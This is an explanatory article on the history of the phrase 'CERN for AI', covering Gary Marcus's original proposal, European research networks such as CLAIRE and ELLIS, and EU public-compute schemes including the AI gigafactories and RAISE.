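# "CERN for AI": the history of the phrase and its three main meanings

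## What CERN is, and how Gary Marcus came to compare AI with it

"CERN for AI" is a name that scientists, politicians and campaigners have given to several proposals for a large public or international institution for artificial intelligence. All of them take as a model CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which is funded by its member states and whose founding treaty came into force in 1954. Some proposals would gather scientists to work openly on problems too large for one laboratory. Others would buy computing power for researchers and companies to share. Others would set up one international laboratory to develop the most advanced AI, and in a few versions no other laboratory would be allowed to do so. Gary Marcus, an American psychologist and AI researcher, seems to have been the first to make the comparison, in a talk at CERN in 2016.

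"CERN for AI" does not refer to the AI that physicists use at CERN. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) describes an example of that AI, a "Large Physics Model" that CERN and the AI company Mistral agreed in October 2026 to develop.

### The laboratory and its rules

A group of European states founded CERN to build particle accelerators jointly, because these machines, which physicists use to smash particles together and study what comes out, had become too expensive for any one European country. Their treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), came into force on 29 September 1954, when France and West Germany ratified it. According to CVCE (2012), a research centre on European integration, the new organisation immediately concentrated on two accelerators and brought in physicists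 from all the member countries to work on them.

Several of the treaty's rules matter for the comparison with AI. The treaty limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and bars it from work for military purposes. CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Member states pay in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote in the governing council. The staff may not take instructions from any government. Members can leave, and CVCE notes that Spain and Yugoslavia both did so in the 1960s because of the cost.

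The treaty gives CERN no authority over physics research done elsewhere. Member states and other countries may run their own accelerators. The treaty does oblige CERN to co-operate with its member states' laboratories and try to avoid duplicating their work. Some later proposals for AI nevertheless use CERN's name for an institution with exclusive rights.

### "Maybe we need the same thing for AI"

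Marcus was a professor at New York University when he spoke at TEDxCERN, an annual conference that the laboratory hosted. TEDxCERN (2016) listed him among that year's speakers, and CERN (2016) gave the date as 5 November 2016. The transcript is consistent with that year, since Marcus quotes a magazine article on deep learning that he had written in 2012 and remarks on what had happened "four years later".

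Most of Marcus's talk, *Why toddlers are smarter than computers*, was a complaint about deep learning, which trains layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data. Marcus granted that deep learning had made machines much better at perception, but thought it had done little for common sense, language or reasoning. One image-captioning system did well on pictures of a motorcycle and a game of frisbee, but mistook a parking sign with stickers on it for a refrigerator full of food and drinks. In a competition using eighth-grade science questions, most programs answered that earthquakes tell scientists about the extinction of the dinosaurs. Marcus wanted AI that could help to cure cancer or explain the brain, and he compared the field's progress towards it to building a ladder to reach the moon.

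Marcus mentioned CERN only at the end, and said the venue had inspired the thought. He described the laboratory as a consortium of many countries and disciplines for solving particular scientific problems, and added, "Maybe we need the same thing for AI." He said companies and small laboratories were working on small problems, such as how to sell more advertising. He imagined bringing machine-learning experts and hardware engineers together with people who study how children's minds develop. He did not discuss who would pay or who would own the results.

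### Geneva, June 2017

Marcus raised the question of who would own AI seven months later, in a plenary talk at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, organised the summit with the XPRIZE Foundation. Marcus described nearby CERN as a place where thousands of researchers from more than 20 countries tackled problems "that industry might otherwise neglect", according to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017). He added that AI should ideally be a public good, but was on course to become the property of one corporation or a handful of individuals.

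Marcus's proposal was one of several for new institutions that week. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017) records that Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse suggested a global fund to invest in research and in AI tools for the most vulnerable populations. Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee wanted a non-profit agency of experts to advise developing countries. Neither proposal required a new laboratory.

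In *Panellists At UN*, an article for Intellectual Property Watch, the journalist Peter Kenny (2017) reports that Marcus argued in a session on collaboration that AI needed an institution like CERN. Robert Opp of the World Food Programme asked who would pay for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that such an institution would not need immense spending on equipment, and Marcus agreed.

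This agreement is surprising, since the cost of equipment is the reason CERN exists. Without the expensive machine, the analogy is left with a large group of scientists, a common problem and open results. Marcus and Russell were describing something closer to a very big research institute. Most proposals of the 2020s, by contrast, hold that AI does need expensive equipment. *CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, bases its case for a joint European effort on the amount of investment that large general-purpose models require. On that view, AI's equivalent of the accelerator is compute, the computing power (mainly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run their models.

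### The argument in the New York Times

Marcus set out his case in full in a New York Times opinion piece in July 2017, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He argued that deep learning handles "bottom-up" knowledge, the raw information that comes through the senses, such as which patterns of pixels make up a golden retriever, but lacks "top-down" knowledge, a model of how the world works. His example was his three-year-old daughter, who had just invented a new way of climbing out of a chair, backwards through the gap below the backrest, without having seen anyone do it and without trial and error. He challenged any robot to do the same. He concluded that progress required a new approach that gave both kinds of knowledge equal weight.

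Marcus then asked who could develop it, and ruled out the two usual candidates, academia and industry. He had worked in both, as an academic and as the founder of a start-up that Uber had bought.

Marcus argued that university laboratories were too small, and gave the example of a machine that can really read. It would have to parse sentences, connect their content with other sources of knowledge, and infer what a writer implied. Each of those tasks could occupy a single laboratory for a lifetime, and the machine would have to do all of them.

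Company laboratories had the resources but used them on narrow problems, because they had to show quarterly results. Marcus's examples were placing advertisements and automatically screening videos. He did not object to this work, but he doubted it would lead to major breakthroughs.

Marcus used CERN as an example of a third way to organise research. It has thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, takes on ambitious but tightly defined projects such as the search for the Higgs boson, and shares its results with the whole world. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory with about 50 staff, was tiny by comparison. Marcus therefore proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, which he thought would do more good if it made AI a public good "rather than the property of a privileged few".

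Marcus's forecast about companies was wrong, at least for reading. Company laboratories, including OpenAI, went on to build the language models that now read and summarise text for a mass public, though Marcus disputed for years that these models understood anything. His point about ownership does not depend on that forecast. It arguably became stronger, since a few companies now control the systems that he had wanted to be a public good.

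### Who first wrote "CERN for AI"?

Marcus later said he had proposed a CERN for AI in the opinion piece, and others also credit him with this. He did not use the phrase "CERN for AI" in the piece. He wrote about his envy of colleagues at CERN and about "an international A.I. mission", but left readers to connect the two.

The earliest printed use found so far is about six weeks older. Kenny's article of 13 June 2017 reports Russell's remark about equipment in a sentence that opens "On starting an institution like CERN for AI". This example is doubtful, because Kenny may have meant "an institution like CERN, for AI" rather than a set phrase. Marcus or someone else may well have said the words at the summit, and an older printed example could still turn up. By 22 May 2018 the phrase was certainly a label, since it appeared in the headline of reframe[Tech]'s *Why we need a CERN for AI* (2018),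 an opinion piece by the writer Steven Hill.

### From machine reading to safety

In Carnegie Council's podcast interview *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (November 2021), Marcus gave his reasons again. He said that some problems are too hard for individual investigators, and that Google or Facebook had enough money to do whatever they wanted but did not necessarily share society's priorities. He asked what it would mean for society if Google worked out general intelligence and kept the answer to itself.

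Marcus also complained that the people who had taken up his suggestion had left out something he considered essential, a shared mission that rallies many people around one problem or a few. He proposed working on language understanding for medicine. Medical researchers publish far more than anyone can read, and Marcus wanted a system that could read a report of an experiment, tell whether it had a control group, and combine the finding with those of other studies. He thought that no single laboratory or start-up could build such a system, and that Google might not put in enough money. He also admired CERN's culture, which he considered less driven by ego than most of science.

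In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) recalled that his 2017 proposal had met with "relatively little response", and was pleased that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had now called for a CERN for AI. Sunak had also asked for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The two models are very different, since CERN does research and the IAEA inspects nuclear sites run by others. Marcus supported both. He and the researcher Anka Reuel had already proposed an international agency for AI that would look for governance and technical solutions together.

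In a post of October 2023, Marcus counted himself among those who "continue to favor a CERN for AI safety", though he also used the older phrase in the same text. He said that many of his original arguments still held, including that some problems are too complex for individual laboratories and not profitable enough for the large companies. But the proposed institution's purpose had changed since 2017, from making AI more capable to making it safe. Nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts or that users could not trick it into unethical answers, and no current system could reliably anticipate the harm that its advice might do. Making AI safe is a different research programme and might call for different rules about publishing.

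### One phrase, several institutions

Gary Marcus, who started the comparison, used it for two purposes, and others have stretched it further. Darryl Wright, in a project for a course on AI governance that began in October 2023, found some of the proposals vague and could not tell whether they aimed at safety or capabilities. Wright accepted that the comparison with CERN may help convey the idea of a large new collaboration, but warned that it could also make people wrongly think they know how to build one that deals adequately with AI.

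Definitions of a "CERN for AI" differ. In *CERN for AI*, the European research network CLAIRE calls for publicly owned AI infrastructure, along with research and early-stage development. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes an organisation that would develop AI for civilian uses worldwide and eventually lead the field. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited CERN as a model for joint research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would go further and forbid anyone outside the consortium to develop the most advanced AI.

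Three questions distinguish these proposals better than their names do: what the participants pool, who may use it, and whom the arrangement bars from doing the same work elsewhere. At CERN, the member states pool money, machines and scientists, the results are open to the world, and the arrangement bars nobody from doing the same work elsewhere.

Now take the sentence "Europe needs a CERN for AI". It has at least four readings.

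| Sense of the phrase | What the participants pool | Who may use it | Who may not do the same work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled-research sense | Scientists and money, for problems too large for one laboratory | Anyone, because the results are open | Nobody |
| Public-compute sense | Public money for computing power | Researchers and companies that obtain time on the machines | Nobody |
| Joint-laboratory sense | Money, staff and compute for one project on the most advanced AI | Whoever the members decide to admit | Nobody |
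| Monopoly sense | Money, staff and compute for one project on the most advanced AI | Whoever the members decide to admit | Everyone outside the project |

A minister who calls for a "CERN for AI" could be promising research posts, a data centre or a state-backed competitor to OpenAI, and these would need very different budgets. Russell's remark about equipment may be defensible if the phrase means pooled research, but it makes no sense if the phrase means public compute, because that proposal is entirely about equipment. This ambiguity has already led to a quarrel. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of initiatives that fall far short of what scientists have been requesting under this name for nearly ten years.

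The monopoly sense fits badly in a sentence that begins "Europe needs." European governments could in theory stop companies from building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, on European soil, but laboratories in the United States and China would carry on. A ban would have to include at least those two countries, so anyone who wants the monopoly version is asking for a global agreement.

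## Pooled basic research: the European laboratory proposals

European computer scientists took up the idea of a CERN for AI in 2018, mostly in the pooled-research sense. One of the first was Philipp Slusallek, a scientific director at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). He wrote an article for the OECD Forum website with the question "Do we need a CERN for AI?" in its title. CLAIRE, the research network he co-founded later that year, dates the article to 8 January 2018.

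Steven Hill's opinion piece quotes several passages from Slusallek's proposal. Slusallek complained that AI groups worked in isolation, each using its own methods, infrastructure and datasets, with no common platform to combine these. He cited the Human Genome Project, in which researchers from around the world worked together to study human genetics systematically. He wanted a similar platform for AI, open and flexible enough for fast experiments, where researchers and industry could exchange results and data.

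Slusallek's reasons are clearer in *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Reality*, his slides from February 2018. Much of his work concerned self-driving cars. A car has to react correctly when a child steps in front of it, but such moments are so rare that nobody can record enough of them to train a system. Slusallek proposed simulating them. Google DeepMind had already trained a program to play Go by simulation, but a street has no known rules like those of Go, so researchers would first have to model its geometry, its materials, the weather and the way pedestrians move, and then combine the models. The slides describe the results so far as promising but "largely islands".

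This is a good argument for a common platform but a weaker one for a common laboratory, because teams that agree on formats and publish their software can combine their models without sharing a building or a budget.

### What became of the Humane AI flagship

The slides also use "CERN for AI" as a name for Humane AI, a research programme that Slusallek and his partners were about to propose to the European Union. It would run for ten years at €100 million a year, starting in 2019 or 2020. DFKI, a German institute that the slides call the largest AI research centre in the world, had a budget of more than €44 million in 2017, so the programme would have cost roughly twice as much per year as that one institute.

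The figure probably came from the funding scheme rather than from an estimate of what such an institution would need. Humane AI was a candidate to become an EU "flagship", and Scientific American's *Europe's Next Big-Budget Science Projects* (February 2019) explains that each flagship received around €1 billion over ten years. The European Commission paid half and expected the participants to raise the rest.

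According to DFKI's *HumanE AI* (2019), the Commission shortlisted Humane AI from an initial 33 applications and gave it €1 million to spend a year preparing a full research agenda. The five other shortlisted projects included two on solar energy and one on digitising historical records, and up to three of the six were to become flagships in 2021. *Europe's humane vision for artificial intelligence*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, puts the consortium at 35 partners from 17 countries. By this stage the plan had moved some way from a laboratory. Scientific American reports that the team envisaged a funding agency that would choose AI projects in fields such as medicine and Earth observation.

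The Commission then decided to launch no more flagships under Horizon Europe, its next research programme. It did so in the middle of the selection, as Chemistry World's *European commission to scrap €1 billion research flagships* notes. The six candidates could still hope for funding as "large-scale research initiatives", according to Physik Journal (2019).

DFKI and its partners ended up with a much smaller project, HumanE-AI-Net, which CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* describes as a network of centres of excellence. Its plans included summer schools, online courses and an industrial PhD programme. The EU contributed just under €12 million from September 2020 to August 2024 (CORDIS, 2025), or about €3 million a year, compared with the €100 million a year Slusallek had hoped for.

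### CLAIRE's network and hub

Slusallek was working on a second plan with Holger Hoos of Leiden University and Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University. In June 2018 they launched the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, or CLAIRE. Their vision document, *A European Vision for AI*, calls it "the distributed 'CERN for AI'". The founders feared that Europe was losing its researchers to better-funded countries and companies. They wanted CLAIRE to cover every branch of AI, including robotics and automated reasoning, and every part of Europe.

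CLAIRE was to have three parts. A network of existing and new laboratories would agree on the fundamental research questions, discuss the most promising approaches and organise joint projects. Some of these laboratories would become "centres of excellence", serving as regional or national hubs. Their scientists would hold second appointments and spend part of their time elsewhere in the network.

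The third part was a new central facility called the CLAIRE Hub. It would have a large data and computer centre, robotics laboratories, and test facilities for things like self-driving vehicles and automated scientific experiments. It would also keep a collection of datasets open to researchers across Europe. Programmers and technicians would work there permanently, but scientists would only visit for a sabbatical or a project. The founders compared this to an extended version of Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists gather for short stays.

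In *Toward a vibrant and exciting AI scene* (Riksen, 2018), Hoos explained that the visitors-only rule was needed because an elite institute that drew all the good people away would deprive European countries of their leading AI researchers. He also said that he would like CLAIRE to achieve CERN's brand recognition, and CLAIRE's *We Need to Take Bold Steps to Keep Europe Competitive* (2018) made this an official goal. The vision document gives a scientific reason for the goal, which is that work done under CERN's name gets much wider exposure, while the individual physicists and their laboratories lose no credit.

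The document left the organisation and financing open. The network grew as planned, but nobody has built the hub. CLAIRE had more than 470 member laboratories after five years, according to ZHAW, a Swiss university that hosts one of its offices. Hoos and Irgens themselves say that Europe still has nothing resembling a CERN for AI.

CLAIRE changed its name to CAIRNE, pronounced "kern", on its lawyers' advice. Someone else held a trademark on the old acronym, and the organisation faced a legal challenge after five years of undisputed use. Its full legal name stayed the same. The new name looks and sounds more like CERN, and the organisation had set out to be as recognisable as CERN. The resemblance may be accidental, since CAIRNE gives the trademark as its reason for the change.

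### ELLIS took a different laboratory as its model

Two months before CLAIRE's launch, a group of machine-learning researchers published an open letter proposing a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, or ELLIS. Newspaper readers could easily have taken this for a CERN for AI too, since the Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) said that the institute would exist for similar reasons to CERN, which European countries created after the war partly to stop their best physicists from leaving for the United States.

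The letter itself, published on 24 April (ELLIS, 2018), names a different model, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). EMBL is also an intergovernmental organisation, but it has laboratories in several countries. ELLIS would likewise set up laboratories at the best academic sites in its partner countries, and each country would pay for its own. The letter suggested that each laboratory receive about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million over the first ten years. Four laboratories at full size would have cost more per year than the whole Humane AI flagship.

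ELLIS and CLAIRE also disagreed about staff and subject matter. ELLIS wanted to offer permanent jobs and complete careers, because it thought only outstanding people attract other outstanding people. It concentrated on machine learning, which its signatories considered the best route to human-level AI, whereas CLAIRE insisted on the full range of AI methods. The two groups nevertheless endorsed each other's proposals, and CLAIRE's *FAQ* says the ELLIS letter inspired CLAIRE's vision.

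ELLIS's founders set up a professional association in December 2018, and 30 research units launched at institutions across Europe in September 2020 (ELLIS, 2021). The ELLIS proposal did not use CERN as its model, but it led to much the same thing as CLAIRE, a network of laboratories in many places.

### The idea outside the European networks

Hill's essay of May 2018 is closer to Gary Marcus's original proposal than to CLAIRE's. Hill called for an international consortium devoted to "pure AI science and research to serve the public good". It would develop a basic architecture for AI that smaller university and company projects could plug into, and would make its work publicly available. CLAIRE's founders wanted European countries to co-operate so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China. Hill saw that rivalry itself as the problem, and thought the alternative to co-operation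 was a trade war or an arms race.

A month later the phrase appeared in Indian policy. India's finance minister had asked NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to establish a national AI programme, which led to its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The World Economic Forum's *India is a latecomer to AI. Here's how it plans to catch up* (2018) reports that the strategy proposed an umbrella organisation "along the lines of CERN" for "moonshot research projects". The article describes the "CERN for AI" model as directing research efforts, studying advances elsewhere and encouraging international collaboration. One country could do all of this by itself, so the model no longer includes pooling many countries' money.

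Later German authors emphasised other features. Daum (2019), in *A CERN for Artificial Intelligence*, focused on CERN as a public institution and on the design of the World Wide Web, which began there. He wanted AI to be public and transparent in the same way. Kersting (2021), in *To the moon and back again*, hoped a CERN for AI could find the fundamental laws of intelligent behaviour. Of these versions, Kersting's aim is the closest to that of particle physics.

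### What the participants would share

A "CERN for AI" in the pooled-research sense mainly pools people and projects. CLAIRE and ELLIS both wanted scientists to move between laboratories and work on joint projects, and ELLIS planned for PhD students to split their time between two sites. Public money would pay for this, but unlike CERN, the European plans did not depend on one very large common budget.

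The results are open, with some qualifications. CLAIRE wants publicly funded research whose results belong to the public. ELLIS would require joint research with industry to be openly publishable, but would also let its researchers found companies based on their inventions and would own a modest share of those companies. Part-time fellows could exempt a project with their home institution from the open-publication rule, as long as everyone knew which work was exempt. The CERN treaty has a stricter rule on publication, but CERN had less reason to worry about industry because few companies compete to discover particles.

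These proposals would not forbid anyone from doing the same work elsewhere. The ELLIS letter states that the laboratory would not preclude other national and international activities. Hoos and colleagues wanted European scientists to issue an "AI manifesto" setting limits on responsible use, including for human-level AI, and compared it to the Russell-Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which scientists warned of the danger of nuclear weapons. Its principles would have applied to everyone, including CLAIRE's own members, and would not have reserved any research for CLAIRE.

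### Can a network be a CERN?

CLAIRE's founders pointed out that CERN's research is itself distributed, because physics laboratories across Europe jointly define the questions, develop the experiments and publish the results. This partly answers the objection that a "distributed CERN" sounds like a contradiction when CERN is known for one enormous machine in one place.

CERN's physicists have to agree on a common programme because they depend on shared accelerators. An AI group in 2018 that disliked the network's priorities could carry on with its own computers and data, and lose little. A network of such groups can organise workshops and exchanges, but it has no comparable way to hold its members to a common plan. The network's founders partly acknowledged this when they wrote that AI had "less need for reliance on a single experimental facility".

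They answered that the hub would house AI's equivalent of CERN's accelerator. Frank van Harmelen, an AI researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who supported CLAIRE, told Riksen that researchers needed infrastructure on the scale of Google's, including data as well as hardware, and that it made no sense to replicate it in several countries. American and Chinese researchers had both because of the large companies there, but Europe had few such companies.

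The argument works for the cost of the equipment, but it does not show that scientists need to gather around it. Researchers can use a computer centre over the internet. They would have to travel for the robotics laboratories and the vehicle tests, but those concern only part of the field. Hoos therefore also argued that good people do better work when they are in the same building. He admired the "fantastic hallway conversations" that physicists have at CERN. By 2020 he was describing an institute for up to 800 researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for 'Cern of AI'* (2020). Leading scholars would receive sizeable grants in return for spending part of their time there. The grants would have had to provide some of the incentive to come that the accelerator gives physicists at CERN.

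ELLIS was sceptical. Its scientific co-ordinator, Daniela Diaconu, told Times Higher Education that the label "AI" now covers so many different needs that no single organisation could address them all. This seems a stronger objection to a central institute that does the research itself than to CLAIRE's hub, which would have lent its facilities to visitors for their own projects. Choosing a site was probably the harder problem. Governments might fear that a hub in another country would undercut their national AI strategies, and temporary stays would only partly reassure them, since the host country would still get the building and the permanent jobs.

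Networks avoid this problem because every country can have a piece, which may be one reason Europe got several networks and no hub. Meanwhile, CLAIRE's founders have become firmer about the need for a single place. Hoos and Irgens now list physical concentration among the six attributes they think made CERN successful.

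## Public computing power: the phrase in European Union policy

In 2017 Stuart Russell said that an AI institution like CERN would not need immense spending on equipment, but by 2023 equipment was the main thing people wanted from one. In March of that year LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets for training AI, launched a petition for an international computing facility on the scale of CERN.

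*Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia to jointly fund a facility with at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic in AI training. Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would run it, and elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee it. The facility would give researchers open-source models comparable to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, and the models' training data. Small companies and public bodies could adapt the models to their own purposes without depending on a large corporation.

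The petition was also a reply to people who wanted to slow AI research down for safety. Schuhmann and colleagues thought that a slowdown would leave companies and states working in secret while public researchers could no longer check them. They instead proposed safety laboratories at the facility, with graded security levels like those in biology, where recognised experts could study high-risk developments and design countermeasures. Their plan for open models has an awkward gap, because they did not say what should happen if the experts judged a model too dangerous to release.

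### Why LAION needed a machine

LAION already had image datasets, which developers had used to train well-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Anyone can copy a dataset cheaply, but computing time spent on one model can't be used for another. In undated slides, LAION put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. It proposed that the EU build a machine with 100,000 chips for about $5 billion and provide it to companies and researchers "like roads".

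Training had become expensive because models improve with greater size and more data, and both require more compute. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the largest training run of 2023 used about ten billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010. By 2023 a university group could have the ideas, data and software for a competitive language model but lack the computing power to train it. AI researchers now had much the same reason to share a computer as physicists had to share an accelerator.

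The petition itself achieved little. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) records 3,627 signatures and notes that the petitioner never submitted it.

### The Commission takes up the comparison

The EU already owned supercomputers, bought mainly for science. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that the EU would open them to AI start-ups, according to *Compute for Good*, a report on public computing.

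In April 2024 the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science. The institute would have several sites and would provide computing power, good datasets and expert help to researchers in every discipline, so that they could use AI in their own fields.

Von der Leyen went further that July, in her programme for a second term. She promised to propose a European AI Research Council where Europeans could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". It was unclear whether the council would give out grants, as research councils normally do, or run machines, as CERN does. She also gave no budget and did not say who would have access. The Commission has since compared two other schemes to CERN, the AI gigafactories and a "virtual institute" called RAISE.

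### The gigafactories

An AI gigafactory is a very large computing site for training and running AI models. Von der Leyen announced the plan to build these sites at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, as part of a €200 billion investment initiative called InvestAI. She called the plan a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", which would let all European scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", develop very large models (European Commission, 2025). Critics later objected to this wording.

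The plan has grown since then. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) describes four sites with about 100,000 chips each and a €20 billion fund. By December 2025 the Commission was talking about up to five sites, and the call for tenders of 30 July 2026 allows up to seven. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four would have at least 75,000 accelerators each and three at least 100,000 each.

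The Commission now gives the total investment as €30 billion, of which €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Much of the public share is not yet committed. In July, Open Future, a digital policy think tank, counted only about €1 billion in firm EU money, which member states are expected to match. The rest of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028 and had not yet been agreed by governments.

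Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies would build and operate the sites, which the public would not own. Public money would instead buy computing time. The buyers are the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries acquire supercomputers, and 18 member states, by Agence Europe's count. EuroHPC's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes these buyers as an "anchor customer" whose guaranteed purchases make it less risky for others to invest. Researchers, public authorities and businesses in the participating countries would be able to use the machines, with a focus on start-ups and small companies.

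No gigafactory exists yet. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received none and had moved the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders on projects of this size tend to submit late. A more informative delay came in November, when EuroHPC kept the 3 December deadline for one of the two lots but extended the other to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. The Commission had hoped the sites would be running by mid-2028, which now looks optimistic for the lot with the later deadline.

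### RAISE, an institute without a building

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is closer to what the scientific advisers had recommended. It is meant to pool computing power, data, researchers and funding, both for using AI in science and for studying AI itself. *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), a notice on EURAXESS, the EU's website for researchers, calls it "a virtual institute envisioned as a 'CERN for AI.'"

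The Commission launched the pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* gives its budget as €107 million from Horizon Europe, and mentions another €600 million from the same programme for scientists' access to gigafactories. Construction of the gigafactories has not started.

RAISE was still a pilot in June 2026, when the Commission was looking for members of an academic advisory board (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). A first call for research networks, on topics including agriculture and pollution, had closed in April. The Commission plans to expand RAISE under the 2028–2034 budget, so its future, like that of the gigafactories, depends on the budget negotiations.

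### A blueprint for building the models too

The think tank Centre for Future Generations wanted something more ambitious. In its first blueprint, from 2024, it estimated that a serious version of von der Leyen's pledge would cost €30–35 billion over three years. About €13 billion of this would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips. Another €6.5 billion would go on buildings and cooling, and €4.5 billion on 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each, because the institution would have to compete with American companies for researchers.

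The machines would stand on one to five campuses, wherever land and reliable clean power were available. The researchers would work in a single "talent hub", preferably in an attractive city. The think tank opposed giving every country its own cluster because chips constantly exchange results during a large training run, and long distances between them slow the run down. It also thought Europe had too few leading AI researchers to scatter them.

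Besides renting out machines, this institution would run three to ten research programmes of its own on making AI trustworthy, partly by methods that companies neglect, and could train large general-purpose models. If the research failed, it could still recover much of the investment by renting out the chips.

The second blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, appeared in early 2025 and dealt with how to organise the institution. It proposed two tracks. In the first, programme directors with considerable freedom would fund teams at universities and companies across Europe, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. In the second, in-house teams would do work that needs secrecy or long collaboration, such as scaling up large models. This arrangement would ease the long-running dispute over location, since many countries could take part in the first track while the secure work stayed in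 a central facility.

The think tank wanted the institution to be able to advance frontier AI "one day". It would release its early models openly, license riskier ones to approved firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own servers, where customers could use them without obtaining a copy. The founding members would include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as well as EU countries. Because the institution would build frontier models and decide who may have them, the proposal goes beyond public compute and comes close to the joint-laboratory sense, with a mainly European membership.

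The blueprint and the gigafactories are similar in size. Seven gigafactories built to the minimum specification would hold 600,000 accelerators, against 400,000 AI chips in the blueprint, and the headline budgets are nearly the same. If the blueprint had five campuses, each would be roughly the size of one gigafactory. The comparison somewhat favours the gigafactories, because the think tank chose its number to match the leading companies in 2026 and the gigafactories will open in 2028 at the earliest. The main difference is who decides what the machines do. Under the blueprint, one leadership would divide the compute among its own programmes, whereas a gigafactory has an operator and many customers.

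### The dispute over the name

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two founders of the CLAIRE network, wrote an article objecting to the Commission's use of the phrase. *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), by CESAER, an association of technical universities, dates the article to 6 February. Hoos and Irgens were annoyed that von der Leyen had said in Paris that she had "launched the idea", which researchers had been promoting for years. Their larger complaint was that the Commission habitually took up such terms to "dilute their meaning, and then repackage them as the real deal". CESAER summarised their position as a demand for "more than distributed computing investments".

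Hoos and Irgens compare the Commission's schemes with the features they think made CERN work. An international treaty gives CERN political legitimacy and steady funding for decades. CERN takes only public money, and neither industry nor any single government or institution controls it. Each member country sends both a scientist and a political delegate to its council. Researchers from across Europe gather in one place for a time and then take home what they have learned.

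The gigafactories fail most of these tests. Industry leads them and would supply two thirds of the money, and much of the public share depends on a budget that does not exist yet. RAISE has public funding and a scientific purpose, but no central laboratory. Hoos and Irgens dismiss the Commission's AI-for-science plan as largely a bundle of research calls. The think tank's blueprint would not fully satisfy them either. It allows private funding and recommends making the institution a "joint undertaking" under EU law, like EuroHPC, because this would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation.

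Their objection to a distributed project is less convincing as a point about what the phrase means, because CLAIRE's founders had called their own network a "distributed" CERN for AI in 2018, although they also wanted a central hub. The complaint about independence is stronger. CERN's member states decide what CERN builds, while a consortium that has to earn a return on several billion euros will have to build what customers will pay for. In *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* (2026), the Italian writer Michele Kettmaier makes the related argument that a European CERN for AI would be a kind of constitution, because it would settle who owns and who governs the infrastructure.

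The European Commission favours several sites partly because it wants start-ups, hospitals and university groups throughout the EU to be able to train, adapt and run models. Most of these jobs need only a small part of a large machine, so they do not all have to share the same one. The Commission also argues that large, predictable orders for computing would encourage European firms to design AI processors, and that the sites would strengthen European industry and make the EU less dependent on foreign technology.

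There is also a political reason, similar to the one that may have left Europe with several networks and no hub. A country that wants a gigafactory must commit in advance to supporting one on its own territory, according to EuroHPC JU's guidance for applicants. The Commission expects sites in at least seven member states, and would probably raise much less national money for a single site.

This is a reasonable way to provide access, but a poor way to build one frontier model. The tender even allows a consortium to divide a single gigafactory among several countries, which would bring back the problem of chips exchanging results over long distances. In Paris, von der Leyen promised both access for everyone and "the most advanced very large models". A site with 100,000 chips could serve either purpose, but a company training a very large model may need most of them for months, and smaller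 users would have to wait or go elsewhere.

### How far the comparison with CERN holds

In the public-compute sense, participants pool money for computing power. LAION wanted governments to own the machine, while under the gigafactory scheme they pool orders for computing time, and scientists do not have to work together. Researchers, companies and public bodies in the participating countries may use the publicly funded computing power on terms that the funders set. Anyone may still do the same work elsewhere, and American cloud companies will go on selling computing time to Europeans.

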